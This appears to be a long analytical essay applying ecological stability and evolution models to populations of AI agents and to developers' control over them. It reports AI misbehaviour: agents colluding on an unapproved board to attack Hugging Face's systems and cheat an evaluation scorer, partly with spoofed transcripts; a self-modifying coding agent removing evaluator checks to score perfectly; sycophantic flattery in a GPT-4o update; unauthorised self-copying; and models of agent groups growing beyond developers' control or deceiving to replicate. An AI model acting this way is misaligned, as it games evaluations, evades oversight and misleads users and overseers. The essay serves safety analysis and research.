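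The result conflicts less with the naming-game studies than the term "mean-field" suggests. Their mean-field equations have several fixed points and predict that a population will usually end at one of them, which is roughly what Qian observed. The result does contradict the expectation that a small increase in an incentive produces a small change in behaviour. In an exploratory comparison starting from γ = 6 and g = 0.7, raising γ by 0.5 left it below the competing reward of 8.4 and didn't bring the population to the target. Lowering g by 0.5 instead cut that reward to 2.4, and all eight runs reached the target.

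### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI redacted some of the report, but the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own technical report the same week.

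Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat the evaluation. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the results.

The developer had intended the agents to have no links. An interaction matrix based on their permissions would have had only zeros outside the diagonal, but the agents were forming links during the evaluation. The average of nearly 60 messages and files per agent shows that they used the board heavily, but not how strongly each message or file affected its readers. Even the logs might not show this, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

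May's result doesn't explain the incident, since nobody has identified an equilibrium that the agents left. The agents' similarity, communication and shared incentive could each explain part of the incident.

Similarity among the agents could have led many of them to the same idea without any contact, as it led Ezaki and colleagues' agents to the same server. But it doesn't explain the work that agents divided up and continued over several days. About 500 agents on the board also didn't join the attack, so any similarity didn't make them all act alike. According to The Decoder, the questions METR wants future investigations to answer include which models took part and whether different instances colluded.

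A shared incentive better explains the direction of the agents' effort. The same program scored all the agents, and the investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. If training had previously rewarded similar cheating, each agent might have tried it on its own. METR also wants investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

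Communication best explains the scale of the cheating. The board let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others, and later agents could improve on it. Without the board, each agent would have had to find its own way to cheat. Most plausibly, the incentive gave the agents a common aim and the board let them work on it together. The agents' similarity may have helped by making their messages easy for one another to understand and accept, but the published findings don't include a test of this.

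An experiment in a safely isolated copy of the evaluation could separate the three by varying whether a group of agents has a board, whether it runs one model or several, and whether it earns anything for a higher score. If agents without a board tried to cheat just as often but rarely succeeded, communication would explain the successes but not the attempts. Blocking the board would then stop the joint work but leave each agent with the same reason to cheat. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

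## Whether AI systems have population dynamics

A common objection to using ecology for AI is that AI systems have no population dynamics of their own. Ecologists use the term for changes such as those in a lake's pike population, where next year's number depends on this year's because pike come only from other pike. In ecology, May's interaction matrix usually describes these changes. The number of coding agents, however, is set by the developer who runs them. If the objection is right, the number of instances is a poor state variable for a stability analysis, although an analyst could still track opinions or error rates.

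### Births and deaths that depend on numbers

The standard equations carry the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Gibbs, Grilli and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of population abundances on the stability of large random ecosystems*, write them for any number of species:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (rᵢ + Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + …).

Here xᵢ is the abundance of species i, rᵢ is its growth rate when every species is rare, and Aᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on the growth of each member of species i. The xᵢ in front of the bracket represents reproduction. If nothing else changes, twice as many pike produce twice as many young.

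For x thousand perch and y thousand pike, the equations might be

rate of change of x = x × (1 − 0.5y)

rate of change of y = y × (−0.5 + 0.25x).

Perch multiply if there are no pike to eat them, and pike starve without perch. Both populations stay constant when there are 2,000 of each. The eigenvalues at this equilibrium are about ±0.71i. Because their real part is zero, both populations rise and fall indefinitely after a disturbance, in cycles of about nine units of time.

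If perch also compete with one another for food and space, the first bracket becomes 1 − 0.1x − 0.5y. The equilibrium moves to 2,000 perch and 1,600 pike, and the eigenvalues become −0.1 ± 0.62i. The cycles fade because crowding makes the perch population self-regulating.

In this pair, crowding in one species stabilizes both. *Self-regulation and the stability of large ecological networks* (Barabás, Michalska-Smith and Allesina, 2017) reports that large food webs need much more of this self-regulation. The study used the seven largest of Jacquet and colleagues' food webs and 12 more detailed ones with 170 to 484 species, and made randomly chosen species self-regulating. The seven webs had a realistic chance of stability only if at least half of their species regulated themselves, and the detailed webs only if over 90% did. Even when a search program picked the most helpful species, the detailed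 webs needed about 80%.

Barabás and colleagues also explain why self-regulation is hard to measure. Populations usually grow more slowly when they are large, but this may be because they have used up their food or attracted predators. If food has its own row in the matrix, a food shortage is an interaction between the population and its food, so it doesn't belong on the diagonal. If the food supply adjusts much faster than the population does, an ecologist can leave out that row, and the shortage then appears as self-regulation. Someone modeling AI instances also has to choose whether to give the computers they run on a separate row.

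In the Lotka–Volterra equations, each row of the interaction matrix is a species' abundance multiplied by that species' row of the table A, so rare species respond slowly. Gibbs and colleagues found that in large random systems, abundances affect how fast a community returns to equilibrium but almost never whether it returns, provided that A is itself stable.

### What sets the number of running instances

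An AI instance usually starts because a person or a program has given it a task, and stops when it finishes the task or uses up its budget. Software called a scheduler decides when and on which machine it runs. Suppose 100 tasks arrive every minute and each keeps one instance busy for 30 minutes on average. The number of running instances, n, then follows

rate of change of n = 100 − n/30,

and settles at 3,000. If a power cut stops half of the instances, the number returns to 3,000, with the gap shrinking to about 37% of its size every 30 minutes.

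So this number has an equilibrium and a negative eigenvalue, −1/30 per minute, although the instances neither reproduce nor crowd one another. The arrivals don't depend on n, just as a fish farmer might add 100 fish to a pond every month regardless of how many it already holds. Barabás and colleagues likewise list immigration from outside among the sources of self-regulation in ecosystems. According to *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability*, some wild species may regulate themselves very little and depend on the wider community to limit their numbers.

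Some instances do start others. Crawley and Tanaka note that developers now train some frontier models explicitly to delegate work to subagents. If each agent starts R further agents on average, 100 tasks lead to 100/(1 − R) agents in total, which is 200 when R is 0.5, 500 when it is 0.8 and 1,000 when it is 0.9. When R reaches 1, the group keeps adding agents until it hits a budget or another limit. Births therefore depend on the current number of agents, though only for as long as a task lasts.

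Budgets also explain some very large groups. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. That figure presumably reflects how much computing OpenAI was willing to spend on the problem, and it doesn't measure a birth rate.

### Whether price and scarce compute act like crowding

Compute acts like crowding only if each extra instance makes it harder for others to start or keep running. Often an extra instance does the opposite. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of language model prices, explains that the cost of producing a token (a word or piece of a word) falls as providers process more requests together and keep their machines busier. Extra instances therefore make the others cheaper until the hardware is full. After that, new requests have to wait or go elsewhere, which is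 much closer to crowding.

Prices could produce crowding earlier, but only if extra instances raise the price and the higher price reduces use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning a 10% price rise cuts use by slightly more than 10%. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens from the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning use changes proportionally less than price. It also reports some evidence that very low prices led people to use models for many more tasks.

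Neither result shows how much extra instances raise the price. If 10% more instances raised the price by 2%, then with an elasticity of one, the higher price would remove about a fifth of the added instances. If the provider keeps its published price fixed, price removes none of them, and any crowding effect has to come from queues and usage limits.

Even full servers may not provide the kind of self-regulation that May assumed. Suppose two models share servers with room for 10,000 instances, and each model's use grows in proportion to its present use, because users recommend it to others. If an instance of either model takes up the same room, the shortage limits the total number of instances but not the mix. If the full servers go from 6,000 instances of one model and 4,000 of the other to 5,000 of each, nothing tends to restore the original mix. The matrix has a negative eigenvalue for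 the total and a zero eigenvalue for the mix. A separate quota for each model would change this, because each model's growth would then be limited mainly by its own instances.

### When more competitors make a system steadier

How crowding changes with numbers can even reverse the direction of May's result. In *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, Onofrio Mazzarisi and Matteo Smerlak study competing populations that follow

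rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ^α − (sum over all j of Aᵢⱼ × xᵢ^β × xⱼ^γ).

The exponent α determines how quickly a population's own growth rate rises with its numbers. The exponent β determines how quickly its losses to competition rise with its own numbers, and γ determines how quickly they rise with its competitors' numbers. The ordinary Lotka–Volterra equations for competitors set all three to 1, but the exponents can differ from 1 in nature. For example, α is about 2/3 when cells form a solid ball and only those on the surface can grow.

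A case with identical competitors shows what the exponents do. Let α and γ be 1, and let competition within a population be k times as strong as competition between two populations. With S populations in equilibrium, differences between them change at the rate

(1 − β) − (k − 1)/(S + k − 1).

In the second column of the table, β is 0.9 and k is 11. In the third, β is 1.1 and k is 0.5, so each population competes less with itself than with any other.

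| Competitors (S) | Rate when β = 0.9 and k = 11 | Rate when β = 1.1 and k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.67 | +0.10 |
| 20 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| 200 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

With β at 0.9, the populations coexist stably until there are about 90. With β at 1.1, they do so only when there are at least six. As competitors join, each population becomes smaller, and the second term in the formula shrinks towards zero. The first term stays the same, so the sign of that term determines whether the populations in a large enough system coexist stably.

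Mazzarisi and Smerlak find that adding competitors destabilises a system if self-interaction grows faster with density than cross-interaction (exponent α greater than β), and stabilises it if cross-interaction grows faster. In the Lotka–Volterra equations the two exponents are equal and cancel, leaving a stability condition very similar to May's. Simulations of 100 populations with random interactions showed the same two regimes, and the result held when the exponents differed slightly between populations. The theory covers only competition, not agents that help one another.

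Nobody seems to have measured these exponents for AI systems. A researcher would need to know how each model's growth in use and its losses to rivals change with the number of its instances. Without those measurements, researchers can't tell even in which direction extra competitors would push a population of AI systems.

Mazzarisi and Smerlak point out that diversity always destabilises models in which each population's growth depends only on a weighted sum of all the populations. AI systems that share one pool of servers could fit this description if their growth depended only on the total load.

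### A population that grows only above a certain size

Crawley and Tanaka ask when a group of agents could keep growing by its own efforts, without its developer's permission. They count a system as a new unit once it takes part and can help add more, so recruiting an agent that is already running counts, as in the Hugging Face incident.

In each period the group loses a fraction ℓ of its units. It also makes a joint attempt to add units, which succeeds with probability p(N) when there are N of them. A success adds κ new units for every existing one, so the expected change per period is

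N × [κ × p(N) − ℓ].

The group grows only if p(N) is above ℓ/κ. If each unit instead works alone with a fixed chance of success, the group either grows or shrinks whatever its size. Collaboration changes this because larger groups can search more possibilities and share what they find. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 units succeed 10% of the time, and growth requires 20%. The chance of success rises as

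p(N) = 1 − 0.9 × (N/16)^(−0.035).

The exponent 0.035, the collaboration gain, means that each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%. That chance has to fall from 0.9 to 0.8, which happens at

N = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463.

In a laboratory test, a group of 16 agents would shrink, although a group of 500 would grow. Ecologists call a minimum group size for growth a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee. He and Edith Bowen reported in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone.

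At 463 units, additions equal losses, but this equilibrium is unstable because a slightly larger group grows and a slightly smaller one shrinks. The eigenvalue is positive, at 0.028κ per period, so a small deviation doubles in about 25 periods if κ is 1. May asked whether many populations return to an equilibrium in which they coexist, which doesn't apply to this model because it has one population and no stable equilibrium above zero.

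The model has no stable equilibrium because it keeps κ constant, which means that resources for new units never run short. Crawley and Tanaka state this assumption and suggest letting κ fall with N where it doesn't hold. Suppose κ falls linearly and reaches zero at 20,000 units. Groups of between about 570 and 4,800 units then grow, and larger ones shrink back to about 4,800, which is now a stable equilibrium. If κ instead reaches zero at 10,000 units, no group of any size grows, so scarcity can remove the danger altogether if it takes effect soon enough.

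Congestion could have a similar effect. In an appendix, Crawley and Tanaka assume that the group's useful work peaks at 1,500 units and then declines because of coordination overhead. Growth is then possible only between about 761 and 2,610 units. They add that this upper limit applies only if the group can't avoid congestion by leaving surplus units idle or splitting into separate teams.

The threshold also depends on how much each success adds. The model assumes that a success adds units in proportion to the group's current size, as if one shared discovery let every member add more. If each success instead added 100 units regardless of the group's size, and the group lost 20% of its units per period, even a group of a few agents would grow, but only to about 73 agents.

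There is little evidence about the collaboration gain. Crawley and Tanaka estimated it from OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark of software security tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other values in the example unchanged, that range puts the threshold between about 88 and 1,780 units. Each estimate rests on three data points, and the benchmark didn't test whether agents can add to their own numbers. Crawley and Tanaka describe the model as a toy theory and don't claim that any existing group is near a threshold.

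Their advice doesn't depend on the exact number. They want developers to test gradually larger groups in controlled conditions, measure how success changes with size, and repeat the tests for each new generation of models. Small improvements could lower the threshold considerably. If 16 units succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, it would fall from 463 to about 244.

### Lineages that fail together

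In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model two populations, people and AI instances, that affect each other's growth. They define an instance as the fixed amount of compute needed to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is a set of instances with the same inherited policy, such as a model family, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment.

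Each instance either puts all its resources into producing further instances or uses a share c of them to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour self-directed and the second aligned. In ordinary generations, aligned instances therefore produce fewer further instances than self-directed ones. But in each generation there is a probability p that a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits the whole lineage. Instances then need restoring, and people may prefer to restore those that have helped them.

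Suppose each self-directed instance leaves 2 successors in a normal generation and each aligned one leaves 1.8. In a shock, people restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until its first shock, which destroys it. A wholly aligned lineage grows by a factor of 1.8 in normal generations and keeps its size in a shock. A half-aligned lineage grows by a factor of 1.9 in normal generations but loses half its instances in a shock. After 20 generations, one of which is a shock, the half-aligned lineage is about 40% larger than the wholly aligned one.

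If people provide only restoration and no other rewards, the aligned share with the fastest long-run growth is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Here s, which must be above one half, is the chance that people restore an aligned instance, and 1 − s is the chance that they restore a self-directed one. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the lineage's ability to restore itself with the restoration that people provide. With a 5% chance of a shock, a cost of 10%, perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the best share is 50%. If s falls to 95%, it drops to about 45%. If the lineage can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, it drops to 24%.

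The model also contains something like crowding. If people can restore only a limited number of instances, the help available to each one shrinks as the AI population grows. This limits the size of any lineage that can't grow on average without help, but a lineage that can grow without help keeps growing, and the aligned share eventually falls to zero. This endless growth depends partly on the model's assumption that compute never becomes scarce in normal generations.

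Dependence protects people most when AI lineages can't restore themselves at all. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects strengthen as the number of AI instances per person rises. In one simulation without self-restoration, the AI lineage did best when 20% of its activity was aligned, but people needed at least 32% to keep growing once AI was abundant. The AI population grew and the human population shrank. With fewer people to repair the damage, each shock then destroyed more of the AI population until it collapsed, and the human population recovered. The AI population later began to grow again, in a cycle similar to that of pike and perch.

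Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions AI can't drive the human population to zero, provided that AI's influence on human growth has an upper limit. This protection is weak, because the population could still become very small, and the proof doesn't establish whether it would recover.

With enough self-restoration, even this protection disappears. In two simulations with the same starting point, the human population kept growing when five shocks occurred in the first human generation, but declined towards zero when only one did. The extra shocks slowed the AI population, which gave people time to increase their capacity to help and so raise the best aligned share. Across 1,000 random sequences of shocks, people reached a safe position within ten human generations in 52% of cases.

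People also have to keep distinguishing helpful instances from unhelpful ones, which takes effort. If everyone benefits from that effort, people who don't make it do better than those who do, and careful targeting dies out in the model.

Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions and caution that the quantities behind them are hard to estimate. Most of their results also assume that lineages have already reached their best aligned share. In their simulations, the median time to come close to that share was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. Developers can change a model's behaviour far sooner, so natural selection of this kind may have little time to act while developers remain in control.

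### Ordinary deployment and self-sustained growth

The claim that AI systems have no population dynamics is mostly right about the coding agents. Their developer starts them, pays for them and can stop them, and having many already running doesn't by itself lead to more. Agents that start subagents are a partial exception, because they add to their own numbers, but within a budget that someone else sets.

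The claim is less convincing for whole model families over several years. Lo and Zhao point out that a family's instances earn revenue and attention that can support more instances. Growth then depends on the current number of instances, as it does for perch, although a company decides at every step whether to reinvest. Lotka–Volterra equations might describe a few such families competing for customers and compute, but there would be too few families for May's large-system formula to apply.

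Self-sustained growth would require much more. The agents would have to add members themselves, the new members would have to be able to do the same, and additions would have to outpace losses even while people tried to stop them. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 tested whether AI systems can replicate themselves, but, as Crawley and Tanaka point out, adding one agent doesn't show that a population can sustain itself. The missing measurements are how fast such a group would gain and lose members at different sizes, and how soon scarce compute would slow its growth.

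## Redesign by developers

A developer can change a model's behavior with one release, which often reaches every copy within days. Species in a lake usually evolve so slowly that an ecologist can treat the interaction matrix as fixed while the lake recovers from a hard winter. May's premise that the interactions stay fixed holds for AI systems only until the next release.

### What a release changes

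A new version of a model may rely on other agents' notes more than the old one did, which changes the links. It may also check its own work more carefully, which changes self-regulation, or have different default views, which shifts the group's equilibrium. When the developer updates all copies together, every row of the matrix changes at once.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the group recovers and how often developers release updates. If a group's slowest-fading disturbance decays at a rate of 0.05 per day, 22% of it remains after 30 days, so a group with monthly releases is still recovering each time its rules change. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that OpenAI made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in just under a year.

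Frequent releases can destabilise a group of agents even when every version is stable. Take two agents that each damp their own errors at a rate of 1. In version A, the first agent builds on the second's errors with strength 4, and the second ignores the first. Version B swaps the roles. The matrix for each version has −1 as its only eigenvalue, so errors eventually fade under either one, and testing the versions separately would reveal no problem. But an error in one agent can cause a larger error in the other before it fades, and switching versions then feeds the larger error back to the agent where it started. If the developer switches after every unit of time, an error of 1 in the second agent becomes 2.3 after one unit under each version, and it keeps growing. Waiting three units between switches instead shrinks errors to just over a third of their previous size in each cycle.

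### The developer as a feedback controller

A feedback controller measures a deviation and pushes against it, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the earlier group of 100 copies, a shared error grew at a rate of 0.485, and a supervisor that pushed back with a strength of 0.5 was enough to reverse the growth. That calculation assumed that the supervisor reacts at once. A developer first has to notice the fault, find a fix and release it. If it acts on information that is τ units old, the shared error y follows

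rate of change of y = 0.485·y − k × (the value of y τ units earlier),

where k is the strength of the correction. The error fades only if k is above 0.485 and the delay is shorter than

arccos(0.485/k) ÷ √(k² − 0.485²).

| Strength of correction (k) | Longest delay that still allows recovery |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | none, the error always grows |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 |

With a longer delay, the correction either never catches up with the error's growth or overshoots, causing ever larger swings. Stronger corrections need more recent information, and no value of k works once the information is more than 1/0.485, or about 2.06, units old, which is about 1.4 times the error's doubling time. A developer that knew the growth rate could do better by predicting how much the error had grown since the information was collected.

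Late correction can also destabilize an error that would otherwise stay constant. A correction of strength 1 removes such an error when the delay is short, but causes growing swings when the delay exceeds about 1.57 units.

A uniform update adds another risk, because any mistake in the correction reaches every copy. If a fix overshoots by 3 percentage points and all copies receive it, the overshoot shifts the group's average by 3 points. If only a tenth of them receive it first, the shift is 0.3 points, and developers can compare those copies with the ones that haven't received the fix. However, a gradual release takes longer, and the table shows that delay can be serious when an error grows fast.

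### Two withdrawals

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to restore the earlier version on 28 April, and free users had it back by the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that one cause was that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. These ratings were a poor guide because people can like an answer at first and regret it later.

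ChatGPT had about 500 million active users when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). Users' conversations did not directly influence one another, so the update was a common shock caused by the developer rather than an instability. OpenAI could end it quickly by restoring the old weights, without first repairing the new ones. The rollback could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

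On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The script got its last reply at 9:57 pm and, about a minute later, an error message recommending another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8.

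According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, the government seems to have been concerned that users could get round the model's safety restrictions. Anthropic objected that it had seen no evidence of a broad way to do so. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Unlike a species, an AI model can disappear everywhere in one evening and return 19 days later with every trait intact. May's method can't describe such an event, because the event deletes rows from the matrix and the method covers only small changes to the state variables. The replacement can also matter more than the loss. Suppose half of a group of 100 agents run on Fable 5 and half on Opus 4.8, with the links of 0.015 used earlier, and each agent builds on mistakes made by its own model but ignores the other model's. The slowest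 disturbances then fade at a rate of 0.265. If all the Fable agents switch to Opus 4.8, as the error message advises, the group becomes 100 copies of one model, and a shared error grows at a rate of 0.485.

Developers can also change a model without telling anyone. Two days before the order, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had reversed hidden limits on the model after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anyone who had measured how agents built on Fable 5 respond to one another might not have known when to measure again.

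### Survivors and assembled groups

Unlike newly started agents, wild communities have been through a long series of arrivals and extinctions, which can create structure that nobody designed. Suppose the species in each pair damp their own deviations at a rate of 1, and each of the two links between them is +1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. As in the earlier two-part examples, a pair is stable if its links have opposite signs and unstable if they have the same sign, so half of the pairs break up. An ecologist who arrives later finds only pairs with opposite signs, like predators and prey, even though the original links were independent.

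Larger random systems are less likely to be stable. In Duthie's simulations, only about 7 in 1,000 fully connected random systems with 20 parts were stable. An observer who arrived after the unstable systems had collapsed would see only the stable ones and might conclude that systems with 20 parts are usually stable.

Developers also discard groups of agents that work badly, but they select mainly for performance and sales, and a short test can miss a slow instability. An error that grows continuously at 1% per hour is only about 10% larger after a ten-hour test, but if nothing stops it, it is more than 1,300 times its original size after 30 days. A developer could deliberately copy the ecological filter by running many candidate groups for weeks, disturbing each one and keeping those that recover. Replacing the model in every agent could then undo the result, because the surviving groups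 had proved stable only with the old model.

### Breeding or evolution in the wild

Selection over many releases might still change AI systems in a consistent direction. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it would favour selfish systems that seek power. AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some spread more than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

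The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reject this conclusion. Their argument runs:

1. Lewontin's conditions cover breeding by people as well as evolution in the wild.
2. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no agent with foresight chooses who reproduces.
3. People choose which AI systems to build, release and discard.
4. Competition between companies doesn't make those choices blind.
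5. So there is no good reason to expect selfish AI systems by default.

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), makes a similar distinction. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control. They agree that blind selection is the dangerous kind, but think AI development is moving towards it.

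Dog breeding supports the second premise, since breeders have made many dogs meek by removing aggressive animals from the breeding stock. Boudry and Friederich add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because people also breed fighting dogs. Müller and his co-authors find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises their argument that breeders selected traits that did not affect people's control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape.

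Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs now play far better than grandmasters but have not become harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its record provides little evidence about agents that can run code and copy files.

The third premise is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that so many users and competitors shape which versions spread that the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders also produced dogs and medieval crops, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. He is right that selection by many breeders is not blind. However, his answer concerns who sets the selection criteria,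 and Müller and colleagues also worry about who can stop the copying.

People can also select a trait without meaning to. A platform that removes the automated accounts it detects will be left with those that are hard to detect. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control with antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees that this would happen with AI systems that reproduce in the wild, and thinks it plausible that some eventually will, by accident or through malice. He expects a contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

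Boudry published his case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) in May, and a condensed version appeared in PNAS with a reply in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even deliberate breeding can go wrong, because developers can test only how a complex system behaves, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly in one conversation in a million, it has a 90% chance of passing 100,000 test conversations without a failure. If 500 million people then have one conversation each with the model, about 500 of those conversations will go badly.

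Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected animals by their visible traits for thousands of years without knowing the underlying genetics. But a breeder's mistake produced a few bad dogs, while a developer's can reach hundreds of millions of people within days.

Boudry thinks that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from people who deceive, and that a model gains no extra copies by deceiving anyone. When developers notice such behaviour, they train against it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people wherever it comes from, and could help it replicate. Boudry's point counts against the idea that models already deceive in order to survive. It gives less reason to think that developers can control deception, because they can train only against what they notice, and any deception their tests miss will remain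 in the next version.

The remaining dispute is largely about timing. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, and concede that this is not yet evolution. They call for precaution because the results could be catastrophic. Boudry objects that excessive precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

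Müller and colleagues prefer complete central control of reproduction as a remedy. This would make it easier to stop a dangerous model, but it would also reduce stability, because any mistake by the central authority would reach every copy.

### How fast directed change can be

The companion to Lo and Zhao's study of human and AI populations compares the speed of blind and directed change. In the model of Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, each individual picks one of two actions, and only one action succeeds in each generation. Those who picked it leave m offspring and the others leave none. If the first action succeeds with probability p, and a share f of a lineage picks it, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth is

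log m + p·log f + (1 − p)·log(1 − f).

Growth is highest when f equals p. Lo and Zhao start with a population adapted to p = 0.4 and then change p to 0.6. Individuals who keep the old behaviour lose 0.081 of logarithmic growth per generation. One individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour.

Under Darwinian evolution, the other lineages never change, and the rare lineage has to outgrow them. Under Lamarckian evolution, named after the biologist who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during life, the other lineages close 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and pass on the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, they first generate variants of themselves, each closing a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the best variant, which then closes 10% of the remaining gap and passes on the improvement, as in the Lamarckian case.

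| How the population adapts | Average generations to remove 99% of the lost growth |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

Much of this ranking follows from the assumptions, since every variant moves in the right direction and the right behaviour starts out rare. Lo and Zhao prove the ranking for long-run rates, but their proof applies here only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. At 5%, natural selection alone would have the faster long-run rate, because learning removes the differences that selection acts on. The learners would still remove 99% of the loss first, after about 45 generations, because they don't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread.

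The model is more informative about mistaken goals. Suppose the evaluator aims for 0.7 when the right value is 0.6. A lineage that starts at 0.4 passes 0.6, settles at 0.7 and retains about 28% of its original loss, while its measured performance keeps improving. Generating more variants only gets it to 0.7 sooner. OpenAI's reliance on thumbs-up ratings was a mistake of this kind. Lo and Zhao cite another from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluators used to detect made-up tool use.

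In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population, because the lineage at 0.6 keeps growing faster than the one at 0.7. This only works if some individuals still have the right behaviour, and a developer that updates every copy of an AI system at once leaves no such copies running. The developer can still compare the two versions if it keeps some copies on the old one, and it can reverse the update if it has stored the old weights.

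### Where the developer's control ends

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled access to the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can offer a corrected version, but each operator decides whether to switch. If 5% of the remaining operators switch every week, 60% still run the faulty version after ten weeks and 7% after a year. A population of open-weight models therefore changes more gradually, as a species does. A bad update is less likely to reach every operator at once, but nobody can recall a dangerous original version.

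Developers who react to one another become parts of the system, so the matrix needs a row for each of them. Suppose two companies each decide how cautious to make a release based on how cautious the other's last one was. If each responds to a one-point change in its rival's caution by changing its own by 0.9 points in the same direction, a departure from their usual level shrinks by 10% per round. If each responds with a change of 1.1 points, the departure grows by 10% per round, even though neither company would drift by itself.

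This link amplifies both increases and decreases in caution. Boudry and Friederich note that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators cared about safety. Hendrycks expects competition to push AI companies the other way, towards systems with more autonomy and less transparency. Both can be right about their own case, since the effect of competition depends on what buyers reward and whether they can see the faults. People can see a plane crash, but many of those who gave a sycophantic answer a thumbs up presumably didn't regard it as a fault.

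AI systems also do some of the redesign themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine does so within limits, and Boudry stresses that people chose the coding tests that determine which of its agents produce offspring. Boudry and Friederich argue that even a fully self-improving AI would not evolve blindly, because it would plan its own changes. Such planning would avoid blind selection, but people could still lose control, because the AI could plan by its own criteria instead of theirs.

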